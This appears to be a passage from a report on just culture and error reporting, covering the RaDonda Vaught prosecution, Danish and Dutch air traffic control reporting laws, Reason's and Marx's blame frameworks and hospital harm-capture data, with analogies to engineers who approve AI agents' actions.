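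Vaught turned the vial over to read the instructions but never read the drug's name. Reading it would have taken a second or two, far less than the five minutes a lawyer needs to check a citation, and the possible loss was a life. Under the Learned Hand formula, this was plainly negligent. Vaught told the nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted", and she has never denied that Murphey died because of her mistake.

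Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. Vaught's lawyer argued that she could not have disregarded the danger of vecuronium if she believed she was holding Versed. The acquittal on reckless homicide suggests that the jury agreed, but it still found her failure to notice the danger bad enough to be a crime.

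Prosecutors built the recklessness charge largely on the override, which was the weaker part of their case. The result of the substitution test differs at each step. Many Vanderbilt nurses would probably have used the override, because the hospital allowed it. Fewer would have mixed a powder when they expected a liquid, and very few would have done so without reading the label. The number who would have left Murphey alone falls in between, because Vaught says another nurse told her that monitoring was unnecessary.

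A hospital with a just culture could therefore have taken Vaught off the ward, at least for a time. Matthew Garvey, a nurse who trained with her and went to law school because of her case, told KFF Health News that he would have fired her too. Whether the state also had to prosecute her depends partly on how the prosecution affected other people's willingness to report errors.

### What nurses said they would do

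Immediately after the verdict, the American Nurses Association warned that it set a "dangerous precedent" of "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes". Janie Harvey Garner, who founded a Facebook group for nurses with more than 600,000 members, said people could no longer be trusted to tell the truth "because they will be incriminating themselves". ECRI called the verdict a threat to patient safety. Hospitals and professional bodies also issued statements, most of which Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, considers vague and self-serving.

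These were predictions, mostly from people who already opposed the prosecution. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses at one teaching hospital for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. They recruited the nurses through posters and recommendations from other participants, beginning two days after Vaught's sentencing in May 2022. A fellow nurse interviewed each of them for 30 to 60 minutes about medical errors and the case, and the researchers then sorted their answers into themes.

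All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. They expected some colleagues to stay silent, play down a mistake or blame someone else. Several were distrustful because managers had disciplined or threatened them over small errors that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. One operating-room nurse asked, "Are you then going to report anything?"

The nurses were more definite about other changes in their work. Some would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order and waited for a written one, even if the patient had to wait. One said she would be more cautious about overrides. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse who followed the trial, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override the cabinet for anything except basic saline. Prosecutors would want some of this caution, but it can hurt a patient who needs a drug quickly. An engineer who has seen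 a colleague prosecuted over an approval might similarly reject every request from an AI agent, including ones that would stop an attack.

The study interviewed only eight volunteers, so it can't show how common their reactions were. Dekeseredy and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree to discuss errors may be more open than those who don't, which could make the interviews understate the fear. On the other hand, nurses who were angry about the verdict may have been more eager to take part. Nobody interviewed the volunteers before the trial, and when they talked about reporting, they mostly predicted what nurses in general would do. The study is good evidence that the case frightened some nurses, and of how it frightened them, but it doesn't establish that they reported less.

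Many hospital workers feared blame before Vaught's conviction, though the conviction may have made that fear worse. Paradiso cites a 2021 federal survey database with 191,977 respondents at 320 hospitals. More than 45% believed that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59% worried that mistakes went into their personnel files. Paradiso describes these surveys as earlier than the prosecution. They came before the trial, but prosecutors had charged Vaught in 2019, so some respondents may already have known about her. In 2011, after a widely publicized fatal drug error in Washington State, half of the nurses surveyed there thought an error would be held against them, and close to a third hesitated to report one.

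### Did reporting fall in Pennsylvania?

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report errors and near misses to the state and has one of the largest collections of such reports in the world. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, count 326,672 reports for 2025, 3.6% more than in 2024. Hospitals filed more than 96% of the 2025 reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
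| Reports from all facilities | About 315,300 | 326,672 |
| Hospital reports per 1,000 patient days | 32.5 | 32.0 (preliminary) |

The total rose while the hospital rate fell slightly. This can happen because the total counts reports by submission date, while the rate uses the event date and also depends on how many patients the hospitals treated. Kepner and Jones caution that small yearly changes may reflect variation in reporting practices rather than a real trend.

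The conviction doesn't seem to have persuaded most American nurses to stop reporting, since Pennsylvania's hospitals filed more than 300,000 reports a year two and three years later. But both years came after the verdict, so comparing them can't show whether reporting dropped in 2022 and then stayed lower. Pennsylvania's figures may also not reflect what happened in Tennessee, where nurses had more reason to expect that a prosecutor might charge them.

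A smaller chilling effect could easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose that one report in ten comes from a person admitting a mistake that nobody else knows about, and that fear cuts those reports by a fifth. Hospitals would lose a fifth of the reports they had no other way of getting, but the total would fall by only 2%, from a rate of 32.5 to about 31.9. The rate changed by about that much between 2024 and 2025, which could have many other causes.

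The legal duty to report doesn't solve this problem, because it applies to the hospital, which can report only what its staff admit or what it finds in its records. A rising number of reports isn't necessarily good news either, since staff may be reporting more of their errors or making more of them.

Researchers could learn more by comparing reports with a separate record of errors. Drug cabinets, for example, log what nurses take out and put back. If a hospital's logs showed 200 wrong drugs returned unused each year, and reports of such near misses fell from 100 to 60 after the verdict, the share reported would have fallen from 50% to 30%, regardless of any change in the hospital's total number of reports. A study would need figures from before 2019, because nurses could have reacted to the charges long before the conviction. It would also have to separate their reaction from the effects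 of the pandemic. Dekeseredy and colleagues write that few studies have tried to measure the effect of the case. The Dutch prosecution of air traffic controllers allows a more direct comparison of reporting before and after.

### Kentucky's answer

In March 2024 Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from criminal prosecution over medical errors. Its legislature passed House Bill 159 unanimously, partly in reaction to Vaught's conviction. The law gives health workers immunity from criminal liability for harm that results from what they did or failed to do while providing care, with exceptions that include willful, malicious and intentional harm.

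These exceptions fit the idea of a just culture, because they deny protection to someone who harms a patient on purpose. The difficult cases involve extreme carelessness. Vaught's jury convicted her of gross neglect without finding that she intended any harm. Whether Kentucky's law would protect a nurse like her depends on how its courts distinguish a very bad mistake from misconduct. If their rulings are unpredictable, a nurse who has just made a serious error still can't be sure it's safe to admit it.

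Immunity also has a drawback for patients' families. Murphey's son told the sentencing judge that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence. Under a law like Kentucky's, a family could still sue for compensation, but courts could not convict anyone for most errors. Legislators accepted this in the hope that more honest reporting would prevent other deaths, though nobody has shown how large that benefit is.

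The law does not limit how employers respond to errors. A Kentucky hospital can still dismiss a nurse eight days after she admits an error, and the nursing board can still take away her license. The nurses Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed talked about both the prosecution and Vanderbilt's failure to stand by Vaught, and the discipline they had experienced themselves came from managers. For most nurses, reporting a mistake is much more likely to lead to losing a job than to going to prison.

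## Air traffic control in Denmark and the Netherlands: reporting before and after legal changes

Kentucky's legislators did not know how many reports their hospitals were losing to fear, if any, but aviation authorities in Denmark and the Netherlands had at least rough figures. Danish reports fell by half after the authority had to disclose their contents, and rose after a 2001 law protected the people who filed them. Dutch controllers reportedly filed half as many reports while a prosecutor pursued a case against three of their colleagues.

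Neither case involves AI, but air traffic controllers do spend much of their day approving requests. A pilot or driver asks to use a runway, and the controller agrees or refuses, sometimes relying only on a radar screen. Unlike most people who approve an AI agent's actions, controllers hold a license and answer to a regulator that collects reports from the whole industry.

### Denmark before 2001

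Danish pilots used to report safety problems voluntarily. The press could obtain their reports on request, and prosecutors could use them, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). In 1997 the freedom of information act forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of reports. According to Christensen's account from inside the authority, *Learning from Incidents* (2007), airlines and other operators then complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority additional information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

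None of the Danish accounts mentions a prosecution in those years. Pilots may have feared that publicity would lead to one, or they may not have wanted to read about their mistakes in a newspaper.

Danish controllers were not reporting some losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case. Parliament then changed the law unanimously. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, dates the change to June 2001 in one passage but the government's proposal to 2002 in another. The 2002 date must be wrong, since the authority put the law into force in August 2001 and counted reports under it from that month.

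### What the Danish law required and protected

The law has three parts, and each has limits.

| Part | What it does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report listed kinds of events within 72 hours or face a fine | Private pilots have a shorter list |
| Confidential | Officials who disclose a report can be punished, and the public sees only anonymous summaries | The air traffic agency's investigators may name a reporter to management in three situations: declining competence, gross negligence or substance abuse |
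| Non-punitive | Reporters are immune from prosecution and discipline for the event they reported | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse |

Most of these details come from *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the online safety reference SKYbrary. It draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic agency. According to the article, if a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller created, the controller keeps her immunity as long as she reports it too. Staying silent is then riskier than reporting, because she could lose her immunity and be fined for not reporting.

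Statens Luftfartsvæsen's *Bestemmelse om obligatorisk indberetning af flyvesikkerhedsmæssige begivenheder* (2009), a later edition of the authority's detailed rules, limits the "non-punitive" system's immunity from prosecution to certain provisions of aviation law. The rules do not mention the general criminal code, so a prosecutor might still have brought charges under it in an extreme case.

Naviair can also retrain a controller, limit the positions she works or take away her certification. According to SKYbrary, Naviair does this for safety and never as a penalty. The purpose matters because a manager who wants to restore a controller's skills will choose different measures from one who wants to make an example of her. But a controller who expects to lose her certification may hesitate to report, whatever her manager's motive.

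### How far Danish reporting rose

In the first two years, pilots filed over 75% more flight safety reports than under the old system. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control. Controllers at Naviair went from filing 15 reports a year to 980.

That last increase is about 65-fold, but the two totals cover different kinds of events. GAIN Working Group E gives 15 both as the previous year's total and as the number of separation losses reported that year, so controllers had apparently reported little else. Under the new law they also had to report equipment failures, deviations from procedure and other events that had seldom reached the authority before. Reports of separation losses alone rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is a much better measure of how willing controllers were to admit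 a serious problem.

The rise in pilots' reports needs a similar correction. The authority had replaced the old form with a new one, so some of the increase may reflect a wider definition. The increase also started from a low base. If flight reports had halved by 1998, as the total had, and stayed there until the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought them to 0.5 × 1.75, or about 88% of their 1996 level. Much of the increase could therefore come from pilots resuming reporting after publicity had discouraged it, which would still count in the law's favor.

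Reporting stayed high after the law was new. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, an average of about 3,700 a year.

The three parts of the law are harder to assess separately because they took effect together. Naviair also made a large effort of its own. Managers wrote to every controller, and investigators held briefings where controllers raised their worries about confidentiality and punishment. The agency set up a new investigation department, let controllers report from any computer, and told them what it had learned from their reports. Denmark did not introduce these changes one at a time, so any of them could have increased the number of reports.

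### The towed jumbo jet at Schiphol

On December 10, 1998, low cloud hid the runways from the control tower at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The driver of a van leading a towed Boeing 747 asked to cross a runway. The assistant controller who took the call misunderstood which side of the runway the van was on, and passed the wrong location on to the trainee controller in charge of the runway. The van was waiting at red lights, which the trainee tried to switch off from a new panel with ambiguously labelled buttons. When this did not work, he turned off the lights on both sides.

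The trainee then checked the ground radar, which showed the 747 at the edge of the runway where he expected its crossing to end. He concluded that it had already crossed, but it had not yet started. He cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 to take off. Its pilots saw the 747 ahead and stopped in time, and nobody was hurt.

Like the booking company's engineer, the trainee approved an action that looked safe on his screen. The radar showed the 747's correct position but not which way it was about to go. The assistant could not easily correct him because her desk had no ground-radar screen. His coach was also supervising the whole tower.

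SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* summarizes two investigations that reached similar conclusions. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic agency, made 23 recommendations in March 1999, all about matters such as equipment, staffing and coaching. The national transport safety board added nine in January 2001.

### Guilty, without a penalty

The aviation prosecutor nevertheless charged the trainee, the coach and the assistant with controlling traffic dangerously. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. Both appealed, and the prosecutor appealed the acquittal.

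The three appeal judges visited the tower. They found all three defendants guilty but imposed no sentence. They treated the case as a minor infringement, for which Dutch law presumes blame unless defendants can show that they were not at all to blame. They acknowledged that the tower's facilities had been "less than optimal", that the prosecution had deeply affected the controllers' lives, and that the prosecutor had regarded it as something of a test case. Because there was no punishment, the controllers could not appeal again.

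Accounts of the case disagree about the dates and the number of people convicted. SKYbrary places the appeal in September 2002, which was probably when the hearing took place, while Kortleven (2017), in *De officier van justitie als toezichthouder bij professionele fouten*, cites a judgment dated November 8, 2002. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* mentions two convicted employees in one passage and three in another. Two were convicted at the first trial, but the final result was three convictions.

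LVNL was furious and argued that the state should have prosecuted the agency instead. Its safety manager, Job Brüggen, recalled the agency saying, "We trained those people, we built the system." Few organizations volunteer for blame this way, and Uber and Vanderbilt did not. The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, thought a criminal case was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out of its affairs. Her concern was reasonable, because an agency that investigates itself in private can also protect itself. But she charged the three people who had the least say over the panel, the missing screen and the coach's double duty.

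### Did Dutch controllers' reports halve?

According to several accounts, reports fell by half, but the accounts do not all cover the same kinds of reports. Moxon, in Flight International, gives a 50% drop in controllers' reports of air traffic incidents and quotes the head of LVNL: "We are still suffering because of it". Kortleven puts the fall at more than 50%, citing a 2002 publication. Brüggen refers only to serious incidents that LVNL reported about itself.

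The sources also disagree about when reporting fell. LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002, while SKYbrary places the fall in the years of the legal proceedings. A publication from 2002 could hardly have reflected the effect of a judgment issued that November. Controllers had probably started to hold back reports well before the appeal ended, in which case the lenient outcome came too late to reassure them.

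None of these accounts gives yearly counts, and most of them rely on LVNL. The agency wanted legal protection for its staff and used the figure to persuade the Dutch government and European bodies. It had also just received 23 recommendations to make the tower safer, so a small part of the fall in reports might reflect fewer incidents.

There are still good reasons to believe that reports fell, although the 50% figure is much less certain. Dutch controllers had a legal duty to report, so LVNL was admitting that many of its own staff were breaking the law. Brüggen also remembered controllers giving a reason for not reporting: "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

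Dutch reports fell despite a duty to report, which suggests that the duty alone was not enough. The Danish increase was therefore probably due in part to secrecy or immunity, although Denmark's fines may also have helped.

The two falls suggest that secrecy and immunity remove different deterrents to reporting. Danish reports fell when their contents became public, apparently without any prosecution, while Dutch reports fell when colleagues faced criminal charges. *EATM Safety Data Reporting*, a review of European air traffic management, likewise lists fear of prosecution and fear of lost confidentiality as separate obstacles. A controller whose employer promises not to punish her may still keep quiet if journalists can read her report. She may also keep quiet if the report is secret but a prosecutor can obtain it.

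### The Dutch compromise of 2006

Relations got worse before they improved. In January 2003 an airliner's tail scraped the runway at Rotterdam, and prosecutors charged the captain with gross negligence. A court acquitted him almost three years later.

By then the aviation industry was lobbying for protection, and parliament was sympathetic. The chief prosecutor resisted because he expected doctors to ask for the same protection next, but the justice minister overruled him. Since December 2006, prosecutors have had instructions not to charge anyone for an unintentional violation if their only source is a mandatory report. They can still prosecute intentional violations and gross negligence. According to LVNL, a report can also be used as evidence against anyone except the person who filed it. A controller may therefore still hesitate to describe what a colleague did.

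In the Netherlands, a report reaches the aviation prosecutor only if three officials in turn suspect gross negligence or intent. The prosecutor told Kortleven's team in 2015 that only one or two of more than 14,000 reports a year reached the prosecutor's office this way. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control provider, wrote in 2024 that there had been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for over ten years, and that it now informs the prosecutor of serious events directly.

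The 14,000 reports cover all of Dutch aviation and were made under a wider duty to report, so they cannot show whether the number of reports from controllers recovered. LVNL describes its reporting culture as excellent but gives no figures. A former manager there said in 2015 that the Schiphol case was still a current issue because the people involved still worked at the agency.

### More reports, fewer incursions?

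Denmark wanted more reports so that it could prevent accidents. The early ones revealed many near runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle almost enters a runway without permission. In autumn 2002 the authority ran a safety campaign for pilots, controllers, flying clubs and others. Christensen gives the number of incursions in Danish private aviation for the next few years.

| Year | Runway incursions |
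|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The authority regarded this as gradual improvement, and it may have been. The number fell by 83% from 2003 to 2006. But it more than doubled from 2002 to 2003, right after the campaign. The campaign is unlikely to have made pilots more careless, and probably taught people to recognize and report incursions.

The number of reports can also fall without any change in the number of incursions. If there had been 60 incursions every year, and people had reported 38% of them in 2002, 87% in 2003 and 15% in 2006, the authority would have counted 23, 52 and 9. Reporting seems unlikely to have dropped that much while the total for Danish aviation was not falling, but private pilots file only a small part of that total.

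Most of the incursions also happened at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a new taxi route or fewer training flights there could have changed the national figure. There are no comparable numbers from before the 2001 law. Before crediting the reporting system with the decline, one would want to know how many flights that airport handled each year, and whether reports from controllers, who also had to report incursions, showed the same decline.

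### What European law protects today

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) now applies in Denmark, the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. It requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed events within 72 hours, and lets anyone report other hazards voluntarily. National databases may not contain reporters' names. Authorities may use the reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame.

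The regulation also bars employers from penalizing staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. Vanderbilt, by contrast, dismissed Vaught after she reported her error. Each aviation organization must consult its staff and then write down how it applies the regulation's principles.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Ordinary carelessness remains protected, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular mistake was more serious than that.

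The larger gap is in criminal law. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they discover only through a report, but the regulation does not change national criminal law. A prosecutor who learns of the event from a passenger or a radar recording may be free to act. Ularescu (2022), in *Chasing the Rainbow when Implementing a Just Culture*, notes a recent trend toward prosecuting aviation staff, including for incidents that caused no injury or damage. The regulation allows countries to add stronger protection.

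### What would work for people who approve AI actions

A company that uses AI agents can copy several of these features without a new law. It can send reports to investigators outside the engineer's chain of command, as Naviair does, and tell her exactly when they would give her name to a manager. It can also promise not to discipline her for an honest mistake. The booking company would need both protections, because an engineer who trusts her manager may still not want the whole office to know that she nearly deleted the customer records.

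The Danish rule for events that somebody else reports suits AI agents better than the Dutch and European rules do. An agent's log usually records who approved what, so a company can often discover a mistaken approval without the approver's help. A promise that covers only what the company learns from the approver's report would then give her little protection. Under the Danish approach, she would keep her protection by filing her own report, even if the log or a colleague had already exposed the mistake. The company would learn from her report what she thought the request meant, which the log doesn't record. The 2009 Danish rules also count the 72 hours from the moment somebody notices the event, which would help an engineer who learns weeks later that a deletion she approved had destroyed something.

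A duty to report needs a short, definite list of what to report. The engineer who handles forty requests in an afternoon can't report every odd proposal, but she could report any request that mislabels live data, or any irreversible action she nearly approved.

Naviair also found that it could not fix every problem alone, because many arose between controllers and pilots. It began meeting the airlines' safety officers twice a year. A deployer could likewise share anonymous reports with the designer of its agent. If engineers at ten companies have nearly approved the same misleading request, the designer should change the approval screen.

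A company cannot copy other parts of the system. It cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a customer from suing, and a court may order it to hand over its internal reports. The Danish immunity also excluded accidents. A scheme like Denmark's would cover a near miss with a database, but it might not protect an engineer who approved a deletion that destroyed the records.

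## Hospital incident reporting and just-culture programs

A hospital can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but it can tell its staff in advance how it will judge their mistakes. Many hospitals do this through a written just-culture procedure, in which a manager works through fixed questions before deciding whether to console, coach or discipline someone. Supporters expect staff who trust the procedure to report more errors. The evidence that they do is thin, and fear of punishment seems to explain only part of the underreporting.

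### Reason's five questions

The British psychologist James Reason opposed both punishing every error and punishing none. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), he drew up a decision tree for judging how much blame an unsafe act deserves. Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to deliver 50 milligrams of a drug per hour instead of 5. The hospital requires a second nurse to check the settings, and she skipped that check. Her manager would ask:

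1. Did she intend the action, and did she intend the harm? If she intended both, this is probably a crime and not something for the hospital to settle internally.
2. Was she under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, did she take it for a medical reason?
3. Did she knowingly break a safety rule? If so, was the rule available, workable, clear and correct?
4. Would a comparable colleague probably have done the same? This is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If a colleague would have acted differently, had the hospital trained or selected this nurse badly?
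5. Does she have a history of unsafe acts?

Reason applies the questions to each act separately. Typing an extra zero was a slip that most nurses could make. Skipping the check was a choice, so the third question matters more. If the hospital had only one nurse on the ward that night, she could not have followed the rule, and Reason would attribute the violation to the system. If a colleague was free to help, Reason would call skipping the check a possible reckless violation.

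Some answers reduce the blame without removing it. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an altitude and set the autopilot to level out below the height of the airfield. The plane came out of the clouds just over 200 feet above the ground, and the captain saved it. The co-pilot had been taking unauthorized tapeworm drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers that wrong, but less blameworthy than taking drugs for pleasure.

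A person can also fail the substitution test and still deserve little blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London in 1988, and a properly trained technician would not have worked as he did. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately, so Reason attributes the error mainly to the railway. The nurse's earlier slips don't make this one more blameworthy, but they may show that she needs training or a different job.

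James Reason estimates from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He would punish the rest, because colleagues usually know who habitually breaks the rules and lose faith in the disciplinary system if those people go unpunished. He is less hopeful that punishment improves the offender's behavior, because a penalty long after the act generally breeds resentment.

England's National Health Service has its own version of these questions in *A just culture guide*. In the copy used by EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, managers must ask whether a protocol was "workable and in routine use". The second condition protects staff from being blamed after an incident for breaking a rule that everyone ignores.

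### Marx's three kinds of behavior

David Marx, an engineer turned lawyer, brought these ideas to hospital executives in a 2001 primer, *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*. His later model, explained in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), divides conduct into three kinds. The definitions and most of the examples below come from ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*.

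| Behavior | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Transposing the digits of a dose | Console the person and redesign the system |
| At-risk behavior | A choice by someone who does not see the risk, or wrongly thinks it justified | Using a drug cabinet's override outside an emergency | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
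| Reckless behavior | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Operating on a patient while drunk | Discipline |

Coaching here means a conversation about a danger the person has stopped noticing. It should also establish why the person took the shortcut. If nurses leave syringes unlabeled because the ward has run out of labels, the hospital needs to supply labels. ECRI distinguishes coaching from counseling, which in many hospitals is the first formal step toward dismissal.

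Marx considers at-risk behavior the largest source of harm. It is also the hardest to manage, because a single instance usually does no harm. A nurse who skips a check saves time, the patient is nearly always fine, and her manager may even praise her for handling six admissions in a shift. After a year of this, she believes the check is unnecessary.

Under this model, the outcome should not affect the hospital's response. If two nurses take the same shortcut and only one patient dies, the hospital should treat both nurses the same way. Most people find this difficult. Marx describes hospitals that followed "no harm, no foul" until a patient was hurt, then blamed whoever had touched the patient last. A hospital that ignores a shortcut because it did no harm also loses a chance to correct it before someone is hurt.

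Marx's and Reason's methods can lead to different judgments of the same person. A pharmacist who needs three containers of a drug for one mixture might scan the first container three times instead of scanning each one. She knows the rule, and it's workable. Reason's decision tree leads to "possible reckless violation", while ECRI, following Marx, asks whether she knew she was taking a serious risk. If she thought the containers were obviously identical, ECRI would have her manager coach her. ECRI's approach is fairer to someone who has drifted into a habit, but it depends on what she believed, and she has an incentive to say she saw no danger. ECRI complains that hospitals often avoid this problem by treating every knowing violation as reckless, even when most of the staff do the same thing.

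### Dekker's objection

Reason and Marx both try to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, argues that the more important question is who gets to draw it. He thinks blameworthiness depends on who describes the act and in what language, and is not a property of the act that a careful manager can discover. A prosecutor may describe a missed check as a crime, while the nurse's colleagues describe it as part of a normal night shift and the patient's family describes it as a betrayal. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, he imagines a prosecutor assuring staff that they have nothing to fear if they have done nothing wrong, and doubts that wrongdoing is as easy to identify as the prosecutor believes.

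Marx's own examples support part of this objection. Everyone would call a surgeon reckless for operating without scrubbing, but doctors visiting patients after surgery follow the hand-washing standard only about half the time, and hospitals accept it. Marx says that an organization can't simply proclaim what is reckless, because staff will watch whether it enforces the rule. A hospital could therefore change a common shortcut from at-risk to reckless by disciplining people for it, and change it back by stopping enforcement. The categories have also changed. Marx's 2001 primer had four, including negligence and knowing violations, so a nurse who deliberately broke a rule belonged to a category that no longer exists.

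Rank also affects whether people consider a lapse blameworthy. Marx found that hospital staff viewed the same failure to wash hands very differently depending on whether a doctor or a nurse committed it.

The written questions are still useful, because a manager who has to ask whether the rule was workable is less likely to dismiss someone in anger. Dekker's objection is most helpful when a hospital chooses who will answer the questions. Reason suggested a "jury" of the person's peers, who know what the ward is like at night. The manager who bought the confusing pump or set that night's staffing is a poor choice, because concluding that the system failed would count against that manager.

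Dekker also offers an alternative to drawing the line. In the third edition of his book, also called *Just Culture*, he contrasts retributive and restorative accountability. In the retributive approach, people ask which rule somebody broke, how serious the breach was and what the punishment should be. In the restorative approach, they ask who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. Under the restorative approach, the nurse with the infusion pump might explain to the patient's family what happened and help rewrite the checking procedure. The hospital would owe the family an honest account and the nurse some support, since people who harm a patient by mistake often suffer for years.

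This approach gives everyone a reason to talk, but it leaves some problems unsolved. A hospital still has to decide whether a nurse is safe to work tomorrow, and a family may say it needs to see someone punished. Turner, Dekker and colleagues reported in 2022 that restorative just culture significantly improved participation in incident reviews, outcomes for the staff involved, and the quality of the recommendations. These results are worthwhile, but none of them measures how many errors were reported.

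### How much hospitals miss

To measure how much harm goes unreported, researchers need a list of harmful events that doesn't depend on reports. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Health and Human Services made such a list from a sample of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. It identified 299 events in which medical care, or a lack of it, had harmed a patient. In 2023 it asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and it published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

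The hospitals provided responses for 266 events. Most of these figures come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and the approximate counts are based on its percentages.

| What happened to the event | Share | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital missed it | 49% | About 130 |
| Unclear | 16% | About 42 |
| The hospital captured it | 35% | 94 |

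Hospitals seldom made changes even after capturing a harm event. OIG had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to tell what the hospital did next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 and made improvements after 11. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required hospitals to report to the authorities. Hospitals reported five of them, according to Fierce Healthcare. Vanderbilt's silence after the death of RaDonda Vaught's patient was therefore less unusual than it looked.

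The 49% and the 86% reported in 2012 measure different things, although TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* describes the change as an improvement. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* counted an event as caught only if staff had entered it in an incident reporting system, which they did for 14% of events. The later study counted an event if any of the hospital's systems had caught it, and most were caught by people reviewing medical records (54%) or by automated monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals may have become much better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it.

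### Is fear the reason?

OIG also asked why the hospitals had missed the events. TechTarget reports these answers.

| Reason the hospital gave | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event harm | 46% |
| Staff could not tell it apart from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Capturing this kind of event was not standard practice | 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%) |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
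| It happened after the patient left | 4% |

Fear of punishment is not among the listed reasons. In the largest group of missed events, staff thought the harm was a known side effect or complication. A promise not to punish a nurse will not lead her to report something she considers a normal part of care. Fear more plausibly explains the 8% of missed events that the hospital expected to capture, but because 49% of harm events were missed, that group is only about 4% of all harm. In the 2012 study, administrators put 25% of all harm events in a similar group, which staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Fear could explain more of the missed reports in that study, but so could forgetfulness or a busy shift.

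These figures probably understate fear, though. Hospitals gave their reasons about five years after the events, and a nurse who had kept quiet to protect herself is unlikely to have told whoever filled in the survey. "Known complication" is also the safest label for an injury for someone worried about blame. OIG also counted harm that no one could have prevented. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), better care would have prevented 43% of the harm, so more than half of it involved no mistake to hide.

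Near misses, which fear could most easily keep hidden, are missing from the study altogether because they harm nobody.

Nurses describe both fear and confusion about reporting errors. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from 11 countries, not including the United States. Nurses feared losing their jobs, being sued and losing their colleagues' respect. In a Jordanian study, 47% were not confident that they knew what counts as a medication error, and in an Ethiopian study, 43% did not know where to find the reporting form or how to submit it. Some nurses did not consider near misses to be errors.

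*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 studies in England, lists lack of time, a culture of blame and lack of feedback among the barriers. In one of the studies, a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals, only 28% of those who had filed a report said they had received any feedback, and 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again. Staff could reasonably have concluded that reporting was a waste of time, even if they felt safe from blame.

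The same confusion could affect a company that uses AI agents. If an engineer thinks mislabeling databases is just something the agent does, she will click "reject" and move on. She needs to know that her employer wants to hear about these mistakes and won't punish her.

### What staff surveys can show

Hospitals regularly survey their staff about safety, and Burlison and colleagues used answers from 223,412 staff in 967 American hospitals to test which attitudes go with more reporting. Feedback about errors was the best predictor of staff's estimates of how often people reported events. A nonpunitive response to error was a weaker predictor.

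Smaller surveys also link feedback to more reporting, but their results on punishment are less consistent. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found that a one-point rise in the feedback score was associated with a 0.366-point rise in the reporting score, and *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)* found a rise of 0.431. In the first study, the rise for nonpunitive response was only 0.040 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City* found no significant correlation between managers' punishment of errors and reporting among nurses at a hospital in Jeddah.

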